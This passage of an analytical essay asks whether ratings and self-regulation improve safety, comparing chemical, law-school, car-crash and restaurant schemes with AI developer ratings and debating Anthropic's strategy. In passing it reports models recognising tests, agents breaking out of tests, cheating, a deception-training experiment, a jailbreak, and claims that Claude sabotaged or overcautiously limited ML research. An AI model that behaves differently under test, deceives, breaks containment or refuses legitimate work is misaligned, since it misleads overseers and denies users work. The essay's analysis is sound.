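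In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. In 1989, the main American trade association created a programme called Responsible Care and required all of its roughly 180 members to join. The programme listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Companies assessed their own progress, and the association hadn't expelled any for falling short by the time King and Lenox studied the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

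King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies, using reported emissions of about 250 substances weighted by toxicity. They adjusted for each plant's size and type of production. Members were dirtier than non-members to begin with, and from 1990 to 1996 they improved no faster. By some estimates, members improved more slowly, but this result wasn't statistically significant in a stricter analysis that allowed for lasting differences between companies.

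The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half during the study, so anyone looking only at the members could have concluded that the programme was a large success. King and Lenox also say the programme may have helped indirectly, by drawing attention to the companies outside it.

They think some companies joined for the reputation without doing the work. A badly run plant can damage the name of every chemical company, but its owner suffers only part of the harm. Jin and Leslie (2005) found similar behaviour in restaurant chains before Los Angeles introduced its grades. Chain restaurants were cleaner than independent ones on average, but franchised branches tended to be dirtier than chain-owned ones, because a franchisee can rely on the reputation other branches have earned.

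AI safety frameworks resemble Responsible Care because each developer sets its own limits and mostly checks its own compliance. The main difference is that California can now fine developers for breaking their own frameworks.

The chemical industry later tightened its programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative said the industry had replaced its old codes with a new management system and added mandatory security measures, which outsiders would verify. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says a government report credited his and Lenox's research with helping to improve the programme. He thinks effective programmes usually have impartial checks and face pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

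### How law schools learned to please a ranking

*Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), by Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, examines how *U.S. News & World Report*'s rankings affected American law schools. The study relies mainly on interviews with deans, other staff and faculty, so it is better suited to explaining how schools responded than to measuring how much the rankings changed them. Many interviewees thought the rankings were a poor guide to quality but still felt they had to improve their school's position.

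Schools moved scholarship money from students who needed it to applicants with high test scores. Some put students with lower scores into part-time programmes that the ranking didn't count, and some gave temporary jobs to their own unemployed graduates to raise their employment rate. Staff also spent time and money promoting their schools to the academics and lawyers whose opinions counted towards the score.

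The rankings were also partly self-fulfilling. Two schools might differ very little, but if good applicants chose the one ranked higher, it would have better students the following year. People asked to judge schools they barely knew could also rely on the previous ranking. Most of FLI's reviewers have served on more than one panel, so they also know the grades they and their colleagues gave each company before. If strong engineers started to prefer highly graded developers, a tiny gap in scores could grow into a real difference in ability.

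AI developers can refuse to cooperate with ratings, as Anthropic did when it stopped preparing reports for Stanford's transparency index, but outsiders can still score them. When the law schools at Yale and Harvard stopped supplying data to *U.S. News* in November 2022, the magazine kept ranking them and changed its formula to rely more on public information.

### Crash tests and the untested side of the car

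Car crash tests avoid several of these problems because the tester can buy an ordinary car and drive it into a barrier. Another laboratory can repeat the test, and a carmaker can't raise its score by writing a better document. In the United States, the government and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, both publish ratings.

In 1994, Charles Kahane, a government statistician, tested whether the scores predict deaths on real roads by studying head-on collisions between two cars. After allowing for weight and other differences, he found that a belted driver in a car with a good score was about 20 to 25 percent less likely to die than one in a car with a poor score. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of overall death rates, because both drivers were in the same collision.

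Manufacturers still designed cars for the test. In 2012, IIHS introduced a test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Most of the first cars it tested did badly, and manufacturers strengthened their designs. In 2016, IIHS ran the test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good driver's-side ratings, and only one would have earned a good rating. IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more vehicles quickly, so they weren't cheating. IIHS then began rating the passenger's side as well.

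Drivers were still safer, even though manufacturers were working for a score. An AI benchmark that developers can satisfy only by improving real safeguards could do similar good, as long as testers keep looking for what it leaves untested. Among the AI ratings, FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks is closest to a crash test, since it attacks the actual model and estimates the resources an attacker would need to succeed.

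But a car normally behaves the same way in a laboratory as on the road, while an AI model may behave differently if it recognises a test. In 2015, American regulators revealed an exception among cars: software in Volkswagen's diesel models detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, whereas an AI model might learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

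### When a rating works

Ratings seem to work best when outsiders can check the outcome, many buyers can switch, improvement is cheap enough to attempt, and a company that ignores its grade faces some further penalty. Few of the industries here meet all four conditions:

| Rating | Outcome outsiders can check | Buyers able to switch | Affordable improvement | Sanction behind the grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
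| Restaurant hygiene | Inspection scores; illness is harder to trace | Yes, before every meal | Cleaning and training | Inspectors can close a restaurant |
| Heart surgery | Deaths, if the adjustment for risk is good | Some patients and insurers | Better care, but refusing sick patients was easier | Loss of patients |
| Environmental ratings | Reported emissions | Investors can sell | Varied, and firms with cheap options improved most | Environmental law, not the rating itself |
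| Responsible Care | Reported emissions, with no outside check on the practices | Few could tell members' plants apart | Varied | Almost none |
| Car crash tests | Crash results and road deaths | Yes, at the next purchase | Redesign at the next model change | Legal minimum standards and recalls |
| Frontier AI | Jailbreaks and everyday failures, but not catastrophic risk | Yes, though few switch over danger to others | Documents are cheap and strong security is expensive | New state laws with limited fines |

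These are only a few cases, and nobody has tested the four conditions against one another. The surgeons' case shows that a feasible improvement isn't enough if there is an even easier way to raise the score. The charity label suggests a further condition, that people with power over the company must want what the rating rewards.

A single grade also works better when buyers want the same thing. Nearly everyone wants a clean kitchen, but Leslie told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) that a single grade would work less well for health insurers, because some customers want the cheapest plan and others want the best care. AI buyers differ in a similar way. A hospital may need a model that discusses diseases freely, while a school might prefer a more restricted one.

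Where people see a rating also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports an experiment with San Francisco's restaurant scores on the review site Yelp. Posting the scores reduced people's intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12 percent relative to others. A special alert for the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9 percent and made a restaurant less likely to get a second alert. FLI publishes its grades on its own website, where someone choosing a chatbot is unlikely to see them. An app store or a company's purchasing system could show the grades when people are choosing, though this would help only with the risks that buyers care about.

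### Disasters too rare to score

Los Angeles averaged 213 hospital admissions a year for salmonella in the late 1990s. *The False Promise of Simple Information Disclosure*, an earlier version of the study by Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, warned that even with that many cases, better study designs couldn't reliably detect a substantial effect of restaurant grading. AI developers have caused no catastrophes for researchers to count, so researchers can't test in this way whether ratings prevent them.

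A clean record is very weak evidence that a developer is careful. Suppose a careless developer has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a careful one has half that. The chance that both go ten years without one, and so have identical records, is 0.99¹⁰ × 0.995¹⁰, or about 86 percent. A rater would then have to grade them on their tests and procedures, with no disasters to show which of these matter.

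Nuclear power is a closer comparison than restaurants or cars, because its worst accidents are also rare and harm people who never chose the supplier. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox contrast the institute with Responsible Care because the institute had the backing of a regulator. It twice gave its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. But the institute keeps its plant ratings confidential, so it is a precedent for expert inspection backed by a regulator, not for public grades. Its inspectors could also learn from years of experience operating similar reactors, whereas AI developers release models with new abilities every few months.

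A rater could instead check its scores against smaller failures, such as agents that break out of a test. This works only if small and large failures have the same causes, and in the oil industry they didn't. An explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people in 2005. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, later found that BP had taken its falling personal injury rate as a sign that it was also controlling the risk of explosions. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it took its models' low rate of cheating on ordinary tasks as a sign that it was controlling the risk of a catastrophe.

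## What executives, critics, former staff and raters say

Executives and employees can explain why a company made a decision, which outsiders can rarely work out from a grade or a safety framework. But both insiders and critics usually have an interest in what people believe about the company. A chief executive who is selling shares wants the company to look both responsible and profitable, and a campaigner wants people to worry enough to support new laws. Their statements are most useful when they are specific enough to check or admit something inconvenient.

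### How Amodei says rivals feel the pressure

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic aims "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". In November he described one way this happens. When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few candidates have done this, other companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". He thinks people underestimate such effects because nobody coordinates them.

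Amodei's account provides evidence that no policy document could, since a company would hardly announce that it had changed a practice because it was losing recruits. But he doesn't name a practice or a rival, and he hears only Anthropic's side of these conversations. Mowshowitz also worries that candidates may praise the practice to show they fit Anthropic's culture, which would lead rivals to overestimate its importance. Recruiters at OpenAI or Google DeepMind could confirm the story, but none seems to have done so publicly.

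### Nathan Calvin's nine complaints

In October 2026, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer known for his work at the advocacy group Encode, listed nine things Anthropic had done that he thought cast doubt on its commitment to safety. Encode campaigns for AI safety laws, and its founder sits on FLI's grading panel. Amodei wrote a long public reply. He called Calvin's comments constructive and agreed that some of the examples were mistakes. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces Calvin's list and summarises the answers:

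| Calvin's complaint | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a team designing its own chips | Ordinary business that predates his call for a slower pace |
| It has made deals for $500 billion in computing power | The same |
| Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI development tasks | The same |
| It spends huge amounts of computing power on speeding up AI research | The same |
| It dropped its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop | It needed flexibility |
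| It wrote a weaker compliance framework that doesn't restrict its internal use of models | It needed flexibility |
| It told Congress that Claude's break-ins were mainly due to misconfigured tests, not misaligned goals | Anthropic could have handled this better |
| It commented that "you can't do safety from second place" | The same |
| It gave Congress a draft bill that would override parts of state law | The same |

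Amodei is right about some of the dates. Anthropic had no dedicated chip team in the spring, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Eyes Custom AI Chip Design as Claude's Demand Hits New Highs* (2026). It confirmed its plan to develop a custom chip on 5 August (SiliconANGLE, *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip*, 2026), five weeks before Amodei called for a slower pace.

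But an earlier start isn't a reason to continue the work unchanged. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, with less than a third going to serving customers and most to research and development, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). A company that wanted to slow down could cut research and development without switching off a product. Anthropic did announce a training delay in November, after Calvin had published his list.

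Amodei's broader answer was that much of what people complain about follows from the strategy itself. He said the race to the top is "hugely more effective" when the company using it is at the frontier, and staying there takes chips, money and fast research. But a company with no interest in safety would want the same things, so we can't tell from them whether Anthropic cares about safety.

The need for flexibility is a weak defence for abandoning the pause commitment, because a promise reassures other companies only if its maker can't easily drop it. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people relied on the old promises and that breaking them made future trust harder, between companies and between companies and governments.

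Anthropic has withdrawn its statement to Congress about the break-ins, but it defended the draft bill for longer. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said the draft put months-old proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company wanted. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that Anthropic seemed willing to accept a compromise he considered unacceptable.

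In November, Amodei wrote that any federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. In 2025 he had opposed federal attempts to block state laws, so this may have been a clarification. Still, within weeks, public criticism of one document seems to have drawn a clearer response from Anthropic than any grade has.

### What Anthropic gave up

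Amodei also gave his own list of nine things Anthropic had done in the past year that helped safety and lost it money or political support. He said they far outweighed Calvin's examples. Mowshowitz agrees that the losses were substantial, but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced Anthropic to act as it did.

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in February is the best documented case. The refusal clearly put business at risk, but Amodei made matters worse. According to Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic's Amodei grows up on the job*, the White House was looking for a way to calm the dispute when a memo leaked in which he attacked OpenAI and President Trump. People familiar with the discussions said the memo made officials more willing to carry out their threat to label the company a supply-chain risk. Amodei apologised for the memo.

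The refusal was also narrower than some admirers may think. In *There are no heroes in commercial AI*, Marcus praised Amodei for it but pointed out that the military used Claude to help select targets before and after the dispute.

Amodei also cited the delayed release of Mythos. He said Anthropic had models of this class in February but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. By his own estimate, the delay probably used up much of a lead of several months. Outlook Business confirms that there was an earlier restricted release, in which selected organisations used Mythos Preview to find software flaws and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits.

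Soon after the June release, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its new models over a reported jailbreak. Mowshowitz, in *AI #173*, says the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to "fix this code", which exposed weaknesses that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could also find. If so, the withdrawal is weak evidence that Anthropic had wasted the delay.

Anthropic's filters against biological weapons also block many harmless requests. Amodei said biologists joke about the filters and competitors use them as a selling point for their own products. He gave no error rate, but a test like Scale AI's Fortress, which pairs harmful requests with harmless ones, could measure it.

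Outside complaints support a similar claim about Anthropic's limits on AI research. *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (Pearl, 2026) reports that developer Pietro Schirano accused Claude of sabotaging machine learning work and said he had built a tool that sends Claude's work to Astra or Neon instead. An Anthropic spokesperson denied that the company degrades Claude's answers about AI research, but said it had limited some research skills when training Fable 5.2. The limits have evidently reduced use of Anthropic's model, but they could also help the company commercially by making Claude less useful to anyone building a competitor.

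Three of the nine examples are political. Amodei cited Anthropic's work on California's SB 53, its support for limits on chip exports to China, and his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in which he called for the government to have the power to block model releases. These positions drew opposition. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning it wanted rules that would protect it from competitors. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought Anthropic's leaders were sincere. Fortune (2026) reported that after the June essay, Sacks said Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", comparing the proposed regulator to the offices that issue American driving licences.

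Nvidia told Fortune (2025) that Anthropic's lobbying was "not a 'race to the top'". Nvidia sells the chips that export limits would keep out of China, so it had its own reason to object. It still took part in Anthropic's private placement in November 2026. Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed. Legislators who took part in those talks could confirm this.

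The other three are Anthropic's refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, its long public risk reports, and a gift of 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund. Amodei gave no figure for the lost sales.

Most of these acts are real, and together they are decent evidence that Anthropic will sometimes make sacrifices for safety, but much weaker evidence that other companies follow. Amodei described Anthropic as the first and still the only frontier company to restrict sales to Chinese-controlled firms, and complained that competitors exploit its biological filters. If the race to the top had worked in these cases, Anthropic wouldn't be alone. *Anthropic's lonely island* (Axios, 2026) likewise describes the company as increasingly isolated in nearly every major policy fight. SB 53 is the main exception, because it binds Anthropic's competitors too.

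### Whether seeking the lead fuels the race

Amodei concedes the main objection to his strategy. He wrote in November that a leading company can do more to raise the standards of others, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". To stay ahead, Anthropic has to improve its models quickly, and each improvement gives rivals a reason to work faster and investors a reason to fund that work. Rivals can then copy the new capability without the safety work.

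Critics of Anthropic's early researchers trace this problem back to OpenAI. Four of Anthropic's seven founders co-wrote a 2020 paper showing that language models improve predictably with more data, computing power and size. Amodei also co-led the team behind GPT-2 and GPT-3. The journalist Karen Hao, who wrote a book about OpenAI, reports that some colleagues wanted to scale up gradually, but Amodei insisted on using all ten thousand chips of a new supercomputer at once. He thought OpenAI should build larger models as fast as possible but not release them immediately, to give it a lead.

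According to Hao, DeepMind put more resources into language models because of GPT-3. OpenAI later built ChatGPT on the same line of work. The lead that Amodei wanted partly for safety therefore helped start the commercial race. Anthropic says it held back the first Claude to try to avoid that race.

He argued that somebody else would soon have built such models anyway. Google's leaders didn't treat them as urgent until ChatGPT appeared, which suggests that the race might have started later without GPT-3. But OpenAI released ChatGPT after Amodei had left, so he and his colleagues were only partly responsible for the timing. Estimates of how many years earlier the race started because of them are guesses.

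Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, accuses Anthropic of "tractability washing", meaning that it makes the safety problem look manageable. He argues that if people who take the danger seriously build AI, everyone else can feel entitled to build it too. In a debate with Shapira, Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, said Anthropic was well placed to work on the problem, but agreed that it would be better if no company were moving towards superintelligence.

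One reply is that some safety research needs capable models. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude to deceive its users, to see whether standard training would remove the behavior. They couldn't have studied this properly on a model too weak to deceive anyone. But OpenAI had the strongest model at the time, so the experiment is a reason to be near the frontier, not to lead it.

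Amodei also argues that a pause would be infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He says the right choices can make the risks very small, and Mowshowitz's disagreement with him is largely about this claim. If careful management is enough to make AI safe, getting other companies to copy it could be worth speeding up AI development somewhat. Mowshowitz thinks the safety practices at Anthropic's "top" are still "woefully inadequate", so he sees little benefit in making rivals race towards both those practices and superintelligence.

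The two sides also need to know how much influence Anthropic would lose in second place. Despite Anthropic's comment about second place, Amodei concedes that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Suppose rivals would adopt 50 percent of Anthropic's safety practices if it led and 40 percent if it were a close second, but its lead would bring dangerous models six months sooner. Leading would be worthwhile only if the extra 10 percent of practices reduced risk by more than another six months of safety research would.

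Nobody has measured either effect, and the history gives some support to both sides. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their safety frameworks within eight months of Anthropic's, and for most of that time OpenAI's GPT-4 was the strongest model, so Anthropic's most widely copied practice spread while Anthropic was behind. But Anthropic held Mythos back when, by Amodei's account, the company was several months ahead, which is the best evidence that a lead lets a company be careful.

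### What former staff say

Jacob Coxon had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic. When he resigned from Anthropic in September, he wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He left before his stock options vested, according to Kim in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*. Giving up that money is strong evidence that he was sincere. It doesn't show that he was right about the size of the risk, but he had seen how both companies train their models and judged that neither was acting responsibly.

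In an open letter published on 1 December, about three months after leaving Anthropic, Shaya Zarkesh gave a more detailed account of why imitation might fail. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* summarises the letter based on a Business Insider report. Zarkesh argued that Anthropic keeps advancing the frontier of AI largely because it doesn't trust anyone else to lead. He feared that this distrust gives the company an incentive to think the worst of its competitors, especially OpenAI and Sam Altman. He wrote that it is hard to lead by example after alienating the people you want to influence.

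Zarkesh praised Anthropic's research, its work on regulation and its sacrifices for safety, and admitted that he himself had been too prejudiced against Altman. Those concessions make his criticism of the company more persuasive. Amodei's leaked memo and a public quarrel in February over a Super Bowl advertisement support what he said about the hostility. In that quarrel, Altman accused Anthropic of "doublespeak", according to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*.

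But hostility hasn't always prevented imitation. Altman promised to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators the same day Amodei proposed them, seven months after that quarrel. Better relations might have helped more with the evaluators' terms, which both companies restricted partly to protect trade secrets.

Other departures are less informative. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, wrote in February that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", but the published account of his letter gives no example of a decision that went wrong. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT, a decision that customers can see for themselves and that has little to do with catastrophic risk.

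Public statements are a poor guide to how many employees share these worries. People who leave are more likely to be unhappy than those who stay, and those who stay often own valuable shares. One employee who joined Anthropic in 2021, for example, has written that working there still seems an extraordinarily good way to help AI go well. Contracts may also keep critics quiet. In 2024, 13 current and former AI company workers complained that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns publicly, according to Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter*. OpenAI had made some departing staff choose between signing a non-disparagement agreement and risking their vested shares.

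### What companies and raters say about ratings

When FLI published its first index in December 2024, Max Tegmark said the purpose was to give companies an incentive to improve, not to shame them. He hoped executives would treat it as universities treat the *U.S. News* rankings. Law schools responded to those rankings partly by gaming them, so AI companies may also respond to the index without improving.

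Companies have mostly defended themselves or dismissed the grades. In July 2025 Google DeepMind said its safety work went well beyond what FLI and SaferAI had captured. xAI answered a reporter's question about the December 2025 grades with an apparently automatic message accusing the media of lying. Mistral objected to how FLI treats open models.

No frontier developer seems to have publicly credited a rating for a change in its safety practices. Ratings may still have an effect, because a company would rather say it adopted a safeguard out of need than admit it wanted a better grade. Former employees could speak more freely, but in the published accounts of their departures, Coxon and Zarkesh discuss the race between companies, not the grades.

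Raters have an interest in believing that they influence companies. FLI's main evidence of its influence is that more companies answer its questions. The Stanford team has stronger evidence, because it counted facts that companies first disclosed while taking part in its index. SaferAI can point to G42's framework, but it influenced that framework through direct advice, not a bad score.

Some ratings don't last long enough to put much pressure on companies. Zach Stein-Perlman stopped updating AI Lab Watch, so the lowest-rated companies no longer face new scores from it.
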